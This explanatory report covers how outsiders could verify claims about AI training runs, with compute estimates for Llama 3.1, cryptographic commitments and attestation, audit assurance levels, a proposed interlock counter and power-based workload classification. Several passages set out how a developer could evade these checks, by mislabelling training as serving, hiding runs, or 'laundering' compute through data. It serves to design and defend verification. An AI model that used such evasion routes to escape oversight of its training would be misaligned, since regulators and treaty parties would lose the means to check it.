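# Levels of Guarantee for AI Training Runs, from Compute Records to Automatic Checks of Training Rules

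## What is a guarantee about a training run, and what levels have been proposed?

A guarantee about a training run is a claim about how someone trained an AI model, together with evidence that an outsider can check. The claim may be modest ("training this model took less than a certain amount of computing") or demanding ("no step of this run broke the agreed rule"). The developer, called the prover in the technical literature, trains the model and makes the claim. The verifier, which might be a regulator, an auditor or another state, checks the claim.

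Interest in such guarantees comes mostly from law and diplomacy. The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A 2023 US executive order also tied reporting duties to a compute threshold, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared these two regimes with Britain's voluntary one and found that all three relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to confirm the figures or to check that developers had disclosed every relevant run. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, also says that self-reporting cannot replace external verification.

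### What happens in a training run

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. At the start they are random. The training program feeds in a batch of data, mostly text, computes the model's predictions, and sums up how wrong they are in one number, the loss. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. That list of slopes is the gradient, written g, and the program shifts every weight a small step downhill:

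w_new = w_old − η · g

Here η is a step size that the developer chooses. The program repeats the update with a new batch each time, for weeks or months. It periodically saves all the weights to disk as a checkpoint, and when something breaks, the run resumes from the latest checkpoint.

No single chip could do this much arithmetic in a reasonable time, so developers spread the work over thousands of accelerators, specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, which exchange partial results over a fast network. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) collects some published figures. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on 16,000 H100s and recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model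 in 56 days on 2,048 H800s, which have about half the H100's chip-to-chip bandwidth. Neither run is large by later standards. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what frontier developers use.

Even an honest developer's record is full of restarts, swapped chips and abandoned stretches of training, so a verifier cannot treat every gap as a sign of cheating. It can also be unclear where a run begins and ends. A developer may start from an older model's checkpoint, or train on text that another model wrote. Developers usually follow the long first phase, called pre-training, with other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the program scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. A claim about "the run" has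 to specify which of these it covers.

Developers want credit for following a rule without revealing their weights, their data or the details of their methods. Verifiers want evidence that would look different if the developer were lying. An inspector who sees everything and reports only a verdict would satisfy both, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that rival states would struggle to find anyone they all trusted with that much access. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the newsletter Amodo, recommends that the parties agree on a narrow set of checkable claims and keep everything else hidden, including weights, customer data and unrelated infrastructure. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a scheme's extra cost becomes a significant burden at 1–2% in typical cases, 5% where regulation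 demands the scheme, and 20% where it has high-level support.

### The five parts of a guarantee

We can describe a guarantee by its claim, its evidence, its trust root, the cheating it must withstand, and what it reveals. For example, a developer might claim that training model K took less than 10^25 FLOP.

The claim has to be exact enough to check. This one nearly is, once the parties settle whether to count failed attempts and whether to include the older model whose checkpoint K started from. "K is safe" is far too vague. Petrie and colleagues doubt that a device could judge such claims automatically, at least at first, because nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough and because a chip's measurements do not reveal malicious intent. Much of the work is therefore in defining the claim, before any cryptography. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and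 colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) treats the step from governance goals to checkable claims as a separate topic.

Evidence is whatever the verifier gets to examine, such as a billing record, a checkpoint, a signed meter reading or a mathematical proof. For the claim about K, Petrie and colleagues imagine a chain of receipts. In an example with invented numbers, three groups of chips issue receipts for 3 × 10^24, 2 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a fourth receipt records the total of 9 × 10^24. The verifier needs to see only the final receipt, which shows that the total is below 10^25 FLOP but not what it is.

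The trust root is the component that must be intact, or the party that must be honest, for the evidence to be reliable. Here it is the meter in each device and the secret key the device uses to sign its receipts. When an auditor writes a report, it is the auditor. Every scheme needs a trust root (even a mathematical proof needs sound software to check it), so it matters whether the verifier has better grounds for trusting that root than for trusting the developer.

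How strong a guarantee must be depends on who might try to cheat. Ansari separates commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states. Petrie and Aarne argue that a company breaking domestic law can tell only a few trusted employees, because any of them might blow the whistle. They cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which involved dozens of people, as one of the larger known cases. A state, however, could assign hundreds of specialists. Both works accept less than perfect security. Petrie and Aarne want to make circumvention not worthwhile for most actors, and Ansari wants tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals and records.

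A guarantee can reveal anything from complete logs to a simple confirmation. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the cryptographic ideal, in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and the other can confirm that the result is right without seeing the data. There are also simpler compromises. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the verifier's representative could study the records in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember. Or the logs could stay sealed, like an aircraft's flight recorder, until someone needs to open them after an incident. Petrie and Aarne also mention releasing logs to regulators after a delay, when the secrets in them matter less.

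### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Three standard cryptographic tools turn up in nearly every scheme.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". The same input always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

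That makes a hash useful as a commitment. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its training dataset in March, trains the model, and shows an auditor the dataset in June. The auditor hashes the files and compares the result with the published hash. If someone deleted even one document in May, the hashes will differ. The published hash doesn't reveal the dataset's contents, but if they are easy to guess, an outsider could hash guesses until one matched. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the data before hashing and keeps it secret until the audit. Matching hashes show that the dataset hasn't changed since March, but not that the developer trained on it, or only on it.

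A signature shows where a message came from. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a chip could sign its own meter readings. The chip generates a matched pair of keys. The private key stays in the chip, and the verifier receives the public key before any measurement starts. When the meter reads, say, 40,000 units, the chip uses the private key to compute a signature from the reading, and the verifier checks it with the public key. If anyone changes the reading to 30,000 in transit, the check fails. A signed statement from hardware or software about what it ran or recorded is called an attestation. A validly signed attestation can still be false, because a tampered meter produces false readings that the chip then signs. Attestations also leave out any chip the developer didn't disclose, because that chip sends no readings.

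### Correctness, completeness and the kind of cheater

Correctness means that declared training happened as declared, and completeness means that the developer declared all relevant training. A false reading is a failure of correctness, while a chip missing from the accounts is a failure of completeness. A developer with two data centres could report accurately on one and omit the other. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want verifiers to know which devices made up a training cluster, because otherwise a developer could report selectively and still pass the check on every individual report.

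How much completeness a guarantee needs depends on the claim. A positive claim, such as "this run used dataset D", needs only correctness. A negative claim, such as "we have trained nothing above the threshold", also needs completeness, because a single hidden run would refute it. Petrie and colleagues outline how a developer could support such a claim by accounting for every workload in its data centres, including idle time, and showing that none of them fed a forbidden run and that the total matches the capacity of the chips. This method builds a negative claim out of many positive ones, but it covers only chips that the verifier knows about. A narrower negative claim, such as "this run used no text from source S", requires a complete record of only one run, which is much easier to produce than a complete record of a company's workloads.

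A guarantee can also either report a breach or prevent it. Petrie and colleagues call the first verification and the second a rule, meaning that the chip blocks the forbidden work. Rules remove the need to catch and punish violators, but they are harder to build and give whoever writes them great power over the chips. As a middle path, a developer could lock its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed period. No one could undo the lock early, and others could confirm that it is in place.

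Whether reporting is enough depends a lot on who might cheat. A good chance of detection may deter a covert cheater, since exposure would bring penalties or end an agreement from which it benefits. It would not deter an overt cheater, such as a state that openly abandons a treaty, which could set thousands of experts to work on tampering with its own chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore set two standards for the casing around a chip. For reports about past use, the casing need only ensure that tampering with many devices would leave visible traces. For promises about future use, it must permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker can get around the guarantee.

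### The published scales

Several groups have tried to order the available methods. O'Gara and colleagues sort them by what the verifier learns. Compute accounting measures how much computation a run involved. Workload classification separates AI work from other work, and training from deployment. Detailed workload verification examines the model or the data, for instance to check whether the dataset contained material on weapons or whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation. O'Gara and colleagues treat the three groups as having distinct technical requirements, so progress on one may not carry over to the next.

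Petrie and colleagues use "compute accounting" to mean a full balance of all workloads against all capacity. To avoid confusion, the more modest practice of recording only how much compute a run used is better called "usage accounting."

Petrie and Aarne ask instead how anyone could carry out the check. They discuss four approaches in the context of a proposed security system in which a small "guarantee processor" monitors each accelerator, but the approaches can be understood without the hardware details.

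In transparent logging and auditing, the system takes snapshots of a chip's memory at random moments and stores their hashes. Later the developer gives human auditors the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. The auditors can then investigate almost any claim about the recorded work. However, the developer has to reveal its methods to them, and skilled engineers may need a lot of time to rule out subtle tricks.

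Automated scanning draws conclusions from outward signs such as power use, memory patterns and traffic between chips, and leaves the developer's software alone. It exposes much less information, but because it relies on typical patterns, it misses some breaches and flags some developers who followed the rules. A developer wrongly flagged might have to reveal its real work to show that it complied. The method is also harder to evade while the classifier stays secret, but secrecy is hard to ensure against a state and impossible under an agreement that depends on openness. A verifier can run an improved classifier over old logs, so cheating that goes undetected now may be detected later.

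With compute-graph declaration, the developer declares each mathematical operation and each data transfer, either in advance or as it happens. The system confirms the declarations, for example by recomputing random portions of the results, and assembles them into a map of how the final weights were produced. Declaring in advance works poorly for models whose path through the network depends on the input, as it does in many large models. The volume of data is also a problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 10 kilobytes of declarations per accelerator per second, or a gigabyte per second for a cluster of 100,000, so the devices would generally have to split the analysis among themselves.

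Framework-based verification lets developers use the hardware only through a restricted set of software commands. If no command exists for a forbidden operation, nobody can run it, and false alarms mostly disappear. However, developers would have to change how they work to fit the framework. A framework based on existing tools such as PyTorch could also inherit security holes from code that wasn't designed to resist attacks.

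Auditors also need a scale for how confident they are in a conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of whole companies. These audits also cover governance, security and model behaviour, but each level requires more evidence about training than the last. AAL-1 requires only written statements about the training process (the proposal calls them attestations, but people sign them, not chips). AAL-2 adds records of how the company allocated its compute. AAL-3 adds full compute accounting and "proof of training", which generally means stored checkpoints and data records that let someone else replay parts of the run. Hardware attestation first appears at AAL-4.

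| Level | Evidence about training that the level adds | Can it detect undisclosed runs? | Rough cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Written statements about training processes | No | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Compute allocation records, samples of logs, subsets of training data | No | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
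| AAL-3, high | Compute accounting with cryptographic provenance, including proof of training | Major ones, if the accounting is adequate | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, destructive tests of sample chips | Even relatively small ones | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues are very uncertain about the costs, and both 2027 dates depend on significant investment starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They concede that auditors at these lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute on trust. A company could therefore pass a months-long AAL-2 audit without any outsider confirming how much compute its models took. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy a very skeptical party in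 a high-stakes dispute, because it depends on the monitoring equipment working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for parties that skeptical, and one use they have in mind is agreements between the US and China.

Shih and colleagues name three approaches for that setting: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the labels, the first relies on trust in people and institutions, the second on trust in mathematics, and the third on trust in chips and data centres. The United Nations brief has a similar grouping, which includes software that makes audit trails hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what developers did, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Shih and colleagues call their three approaches complementary, which does not imply a ranking.

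### Why there is no single ladder

On all the scales, the weakest evidence is the developer's own word and records, and stronger evidence depends less on these. The methods that produce stronger evidence also tend to be less mature. In April 2026, Ansari rated the feasibility of 20 hardware-level mechanisms and found that billing records and other data from cloud providers were usable immediately, while on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training still needed research and development. Those two are among the mechanisms a treaty would need most.

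Still, the scales do not combine into a single ranking, because a method that is ready to use can also rank high on assurance. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable today, and it needs no new technology, yet Brundage and colleagues reserve short-notice inspections for AAL-4. A surprise visit is valuable because the developer cannot prepare for it. The four approaches of Petrie and Aarne are also not in order of increasing assurance. Automated scanning comes after logging on their list and does better on privacy and auditors' time, but an engineer can establish far more from the full snapshots than a classifier can from power curves.

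The greatest mismatch is between correctness and completeness. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else about the underlying data. It is among the best ways to get correctness and confidentiality together, but it cannot help find a second run in an undeclared building. An electricity meter on that building would show that something large is running, but not which model is being trained or whether the work is training at all. A verifier worried about hidden runs should therefore prefer the meter, even though it cannot help determine whether a declared run used a prohibited dataset. This mismatch is a good reason to accept Amodo's conclusion that verification schemes should be layered and used alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

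The table below lists six levels, ordered roughly from a record of compute alone to an automatic check of whether a training run followed a rule. Each level has an entry for all five parts of a guarantee, because a method can be strong on one part and weak on another.

| Level | Claim it can support | Evidence | Trust root | Cheating it can miss | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
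| Usage accounting | The run used this much compute | Billing records, chip-hours, meter readings | Whoever keeps the records, or the meter | Work booked under a false label; chips outside the accounts | Totals, timing and type of hardware |
| Workload classification | The chips were training, serving users or doing something else | Patterns in power, memory and network traffic | The sensors and the classifier | Work that resembles something harmless | The general pattern of activity |
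| Transcript audit | The declared data and code produced this model | Checkpoints, data and code under commitments; repeats of sampled stretches | The auditor and the machines that repeat the work | Runs that nobody declared | A great deal, unless the audit takes place in a controlled setting |
| Attestation | This device ran or recorded what the statement describes | Signed statements from hardware or software | The device's keys, meters and casing, and its manufacturer | Tampered devices; devices outside the scheme | As much or as little as the statement contains |
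| Zero-knowledge proof | A precise statement holds for the committed data and weights | A cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | Undeclared runs; commitments to the wrong data | Only that the statement is true |
| Automatic rule check | The run complied with a stated rule | Trusted evidence from other levels, which a program evaluates | The trust root of that evidence, plus the program | Loopholes in the rule; anything the evidence leaves out | As little as a yes or no |

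## What can a record of total compute show?

Usage accounting is the least demanding level of guarantee. It supports claims such as "training this model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP". Developers normally estimate the total for a large run, from either the model's design or the hardware, rather than count every operation. The two methods use different inputs, so a verifier can compare their results. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good example because Meta published nearly all the inputs.

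### Estimating from the model

The first method needs two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, which for this purpose means the weights. D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which the program splits its training text. The 6 comes from the steps of training. When the model processes a token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out the gradient takes about twice as many again, which adds four. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is

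6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which matches the figure Meta published.

The formula leaves out some of the work, mainly in attention, the step where the model relates the tokens of a text to one another. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compared the simple formula with a detailed calculation for this model. The detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 operations, about 7% more than the formula. The gap is small because only about 5% of the training used very long texts.

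A verifier could make a much larger error by using the wrong N. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which process each token with only a small part of the network, so only that part does any arithmetic. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters. With all 400 billion, it would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 30 times too high and would wrongly put the model above a 10^25 threshold.

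### Estimating from the chips

The second method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most arithmetic a chip could do in a second if it never had to wait. NVIDIA gives 989 trillion operations per second for the H100 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that goes into useful work on the model. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or for the results of an earlier step.

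Meta used up to 16,384 H100s. Its model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model. That is the same as running all 16,384 chips for about 78 days. At full speed, they would have performed

16,384 chips × 78.4 days × 86,400 seconds per day × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Meta reported utilisation of 38–43%, depending on the stage of training, which lowers the estimate to 4.2–4.7 × 10^25. This is 10–25% above the first estimate, but neither has to be wrong. Meta's utilisation figures describe particular configurations while they were running, whereas the chip-hours probably include time lost to interruptions and some work outside the main phase. The two estimates would agree if utilisation averaged 34.5% over all the chip-hours.

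An outsider would usually have to guess the utilisation, and the guess matters a lot:

| Assumed utilisation | Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The top of this range is two-thirds higher than the bottom for the same chips and hours. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the usual range for language models, which would widen the estimate to 2.2–6.6 × 10^25. All of these estimates put Llama above 10^25. But for a run with twice the chip-hours, the range from 30% to 50% would give about 6.6 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26, so a verifier could not tell whether the developer had crossed 10^26.

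The number format is another source of error. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second in the coarser 8-bit format FP8, twice its speed in BF16. A verifier who has the correct utilisation for the format actually used, but applies it to the other format's peak speed, will be off by a factor of two.

### Comparing the two estimates

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both estimates. If the two differ by more than a factor of ten, or conflict with the developer's other disclosures, that would be evidence of a false report. But honest estimates by the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, so a developer that understated its compute by a third could easily pass. The developer also supplies the inputs to both formulas, so a consistent set of false inputs would pass too, unless the verifier could check at least one of them independently.

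The methods also differ in what they reveal. Developers often treat the number of parameters and tokens as trade secrets, while the size of a cluster is less sensitive and sometimes public. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation. It also works for any kind of training but, unlike the formula based on parameters, cannot show how much compute went into each technique. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe both methods and, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, require estimates to be accurate to within 30%.

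The parties have to agree on what compute to count before they can compare totals, because otherwise two honest developers could report very different totals for similar work. Erben and colleagues would leave out experiments that a developer abandoned and compute that another model used to write training text, though they acknowledge that the EU's AI Act mentions generating such synthetic text among the activities that count. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts, the sum is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They concede that this rule could let a developer hide compute.

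Operations can also differ in how much computation they involve. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with much simpler additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for these models, but they get that figure by comparing energy use, so it is not strictly a count of operations.

### What cloud providers already record

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has its own record of the work. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used privacy policies and interviews to find out what these companies already recorded. For billing, the providers recorded which hardware each customer had and for how long. To maintain their clusters, they recorded power consumption and network traffic, and some also logged how busy each chip's cores and memory were. They did not normally inspect customers' code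 or data. Heim and colleagues judged that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing data, although they could fake much of their identity information.

A provider can estimate a customer's compute budget from the billing data by multiplying chips, hours, peak speed and an assumed utilisation. Heim and colleagues say that a run of 10^26 operations would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the peak speed above, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and roughly 38,000 would be enough for 10^26. A reporting rule that covered only customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss some runs above 10^26 operations.

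A compute budget is only an upper bound for any one run. The same chips could spend three months training one large model, training a dozen small ones, or answering users' questions, and the estimated total would be the same. Reading the counters inside the chips would replace the assumed utilisation with a measured one, but the provider still couldn't assume that every operation belonged to the same job.

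An upper bound is most useful when it is low. A customer whose whole compute budget for the year was 4 × 10^24 FLOP cannot have done a 10^25 FLOP run on that provider's machines. If the budget was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, such a run was possible, and the provider would need other evidence to find out whether it happened.

The bound also applies to only one provider. A customer could train a model partly with one company and finish with another, staying below the threshold at both. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, which would still make a customer using a very large cluster for a short time noticeable. Records of data entering and leaving the cluster could also help show whether outside machines took part. Ansari points out that billing records do not cover developers' own data centres. Erben and colleagues add that the developer and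 the provider may be closely integrated or even the same company, which would make the provider's record little better as evidence than the developer's own.

Petrie and Aarne describe how a developer with its own data centre could give a false account of how it used the chips. Suppose the data centre performs 4 × 10^25 FLOP in three months. The developer reports that 80% of this went to serving users and 20% to training, which puts training at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below 10^25. In fact, all of it went into one training run, so the developer has understated its training compute by a factor of five. Comparing the total with the capacity of the installed chips would not expose this, because the total is correct and nobody has tampered with a meter. In a variation, the developer admits that all the work was training but presents one long run as several unrelated ones.

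A verifier could look for physical signs of what the chips were doing, such as their power use. Petrie and Aarne instead propose attaching the count to the data.

### A counter that travels with the data

Their design puts a protected device, which they call an interlock, between each accelerator and the network, so that everything the accelerator sends or receives passes through it. The interlock keeps a count of the operations its own accelerator has performed. The aim is to work out, for any piece of data, how many operations anywhere in the cluster could have contributed to it. The procedure has four steps:

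1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again, leaving it off long enough to erase its memory. This ensures that no uncounted results remain from earlier work.
2. The interlock creates a new session identity, which is a long number unique to that chip and session, and sets its count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its entire log, which lists every source it has heard of and the count for each.
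4. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own log. For sources already there, it keeps whichever count is higher.

Having each chip keep a single running total and pass it on does not work, and Petrie and Aarne use a small example to show why. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | With a single total | With a count for each source |
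|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B | B has 2,000 | B's log: A 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | B has 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000; B 1,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000; B 1,000; sum 3,000 |

The correct total is 3,000. The single total counts A's first 2,000 operations twice, because nothing in the 3,000 that A receives from B shows that they are already included. In a real training run, chips exchange results constantly, so the error would soon become very large. With separate entries, A matches the entry for its own session and keeps only the higher figure. This is safe because a count can only rise during a session, so the higher of two figures for the same source is always more recent and includes the other.

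The log is fairly small. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the identity and 12 bytes for the count, so a million sources take up about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. A log of that size would add about 3% to a one-gigabyte transfer, but it would be much larger than a short message. They suggest that, if necessary, devices in the middle of the network could summarise the counts for groups of chips.

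During a long transfer, an accelerator could keep computing after its interlock has sent the log and add the new results to the end of the message. To cover this extra computation, the interlock adds an allowance to its own count in advance and stops the transfer if the accelerator exceeds the allowance. This makes the count slightly too high, but the error does not grow as the data moves around, because the other interlocks keep the highest value and never add the allowance again.

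When someone exports the finished weights, the interlock can sign a certificate containing the full log. If two parts of a project later merge, a verifier can compare the session identities to avoid counting shared work twice.

In the data centre that reported 80% of its work as serving users, the certificate for the new model would include every chip that had contributed to its weights, whatever the developer had called the work. The count can be too high, since it includes any operation that *could* have influenced the result. It can also miss work that mattered, such as failed attempts to generate worked examples for training, which Petrie and Aarne mention. If a chip discards its failures without sending them, its operations don't appear in any other chip's log.

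All of this is a proposed design, and it depends on an accurate local count. Ansari reports that H100s already contain counters for floating-point operations, but their designers meant them for debugging, so they do little to stop a determined cheater.

### Data from outside the cluster

The counter can miss compute used in earlier runs. Training data comes from outside the cluster without a log, so a developer could label the results of an earlier run as ordinary data and bring them in with a compute count of zero. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering" and offer two ways to deal with it.

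One option is to have an auditor verify where the data came from. The interlock records the hash and amount of everything that comes in. An auditor inspects the dataset, perhaps by tracing the sources of random samples, and signs a statement that people wrote it. If the hash of the audited dataset matches the one in the log, the verifier can accept that no hidden compute went into producing the data. The audit takes a lot of work, and checking that people wrote a text is likely to be difficult now that models produce so much text.

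The other option is to make the developer wait before using the data. An auditor or a public blockchain confirms only that the hash of the data existed a certain time ago. The data could still come from an earlier run, but the developer has lost time by using it. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop two clusters from working on the same model in parallel, because they would need to exchange results continually. The delay would have to be months to discourage a developer from continuing an old run under a new name. The system could let in small amounts of unexplained data without delay, as long as it logged them to keep the total small.

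Petrie and Aarne give the example of a system that halts every run at 10^26 FLOP and requires a three-month delay. To reach 10^27, a developer would have to chain ten runs together, and the nine gaps between them would add up to 27 months of waiting. Petrie and Aarne say the process would take at least 30 months, which is right only if the runs themselves take at least three months altogether, or if the developer also has to wait before the first one. If each run took a month, the total would be 37 months. This correction changes their conclusion little, since even 27 months is a very long delay in this field.

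### What a perfect count leaves open

Even a perfectly accurate count of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would give a verifier no information about the content of a model's training data. Meta reports that about half of Llama's training tokens were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in other languages. Training on the same number of tokens from a mixture full of material on weapons would have produced the same count.

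A verifier can't learn much about the training method from the count either. Training a model with half as many parameters on twice as many tokens would give the same count of 3.8 × 10^25, and so could a run with a large share of reinforcement learning. The verifier also can't infer the model's purpose, since the developer might be building a translation tool or a system for breaking into computers. The developer could make separate claims about data and methods, but the verifier would need other evidence for them.

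Capability is a harder case, because legal thresholds rest largely on the assumption that more compute makes a model more capable. This assumption holds well as long as a developer keeps to one set of methods. Before training its largest model, Meta trained a series of small ones with up to 10^22 FLOP. It used these and its older Llama 2 models to predict the large model's score on the ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. The final run used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small ones, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the prediction was only slightly too low.

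### Is compute still a useful proxy?

Compute is a much weaker guide to capability when comparing models from different developers and years. In a 2024 critique discussed by Erben and colleagues, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that a fixed compute threshold does not account for improvements from better data and methods.

A FLOP count that placed a model near the frontier in 2024 no longer does. *Llama 3.1-405B*, a page from the AI research group Epoch AI, ranks the model second of 67 at its release but tied for 169th of 248 by December 2026. The model's score is close to the best on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (85% against 88%), but far below the best on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks (8% against 93%). We can't tell from the ranking alone how much of the change came from better methods and how much from bigger budgets, since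 developers of newer models may also have used more compute.

A fixed threshold can also miss capable models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. If a model needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP one year, an equally capable model would need less than 10^25 the next and would fall below the threshold. Ansari, writing in April 2026, counts such efficiency gains among the main threats to governance based on compute. He also mentions that developers could get around a threshold through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output).

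Post-training, the work that follows the long first phase of training, can improve a model with little compute. Erben and colleagues examined Tülu 405B, a model that builds on Llama. One stage, in which the model learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. They call this gain marginal but warn that techniques using so little compute can greatly improve particular abilities, including some that matter for safety. An estimate of total compute with a 30% margin of error couldn't reveal a stage this small. Post-training sometimes takes a much larger share, and they cite an estimate of about 20% of the compute budget for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer when people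 use it, which adds nothing to the count of training compute.

Erben and colleagues accept much of this criticism but defend a more limited use of compute. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it, at least roughly, without seeing the model. Only a few companies can afford very large runs. They think no other measure available before release does as well on all these points. They would use a compute threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, review the threshold twice a year, and use other criteria to catch dangerous models below it.

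This defence seems right. If compute is used only to decide which models get a closer look, then a threshold that catches an outdated model such as Llama 3.1 405B leads to one unnecessary evaluation. Missing a capable model is more serious, which is why the other grounds are needed. But the defence doesn't show that a model must be harmless because its training took little compute.

The weakening link also affects Erben and colleagues' recommendation to investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, since the developer may have understated it. This check would work best if all developers were about equally efficient. When some are well ahead of others, such a model may come from a developer with better methods, so a verifier would need more evidence before accusing anyone.

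## Can measurements tell what kind of work the chips are doing?

Workload classification is a way to catch a developer that reports its total compute accurately but records a training run as serving users. The verifier infers the kind of work from physical signs such as power draw, memory use and network traffic, without seeing the model, the data or the code.

### Why training and serving look different

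When a chip serves a user, it only runs the model forward. It processes the whole prompt at once, then generates the answer token by token. According to *Toward Sustainable Distributed LLM Inference* (2026), processing the prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while generating the answer depends more on memory and can leave much of the chip's computing power unused.

Each step of training has three phases: the forward pass (making predictions), the backward pass (working out the gradient) and the update of the weights. Serving uses only the forward pass. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the electric current of a single accelerator and found the update the easiest phase to recognise. They attribute this to a brief dip in power, which occurs because the chip does little arithmetic while it moves the weights in and out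 of memory. Training also fills memory differently from serving, because the chip has to store gradients and other working data as well as the weights.

On a large cluster, timing gives a stronger sign of what kind of work the chips are doing. All the chips compute at once, pause to exchange their results, and start again. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power can fall by 80% almost instantly at the pause, so the power draw of a job on 50,000 accelerators might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. The cycle takes roughly a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) cites studies in which computing takes up 55–80% of it.

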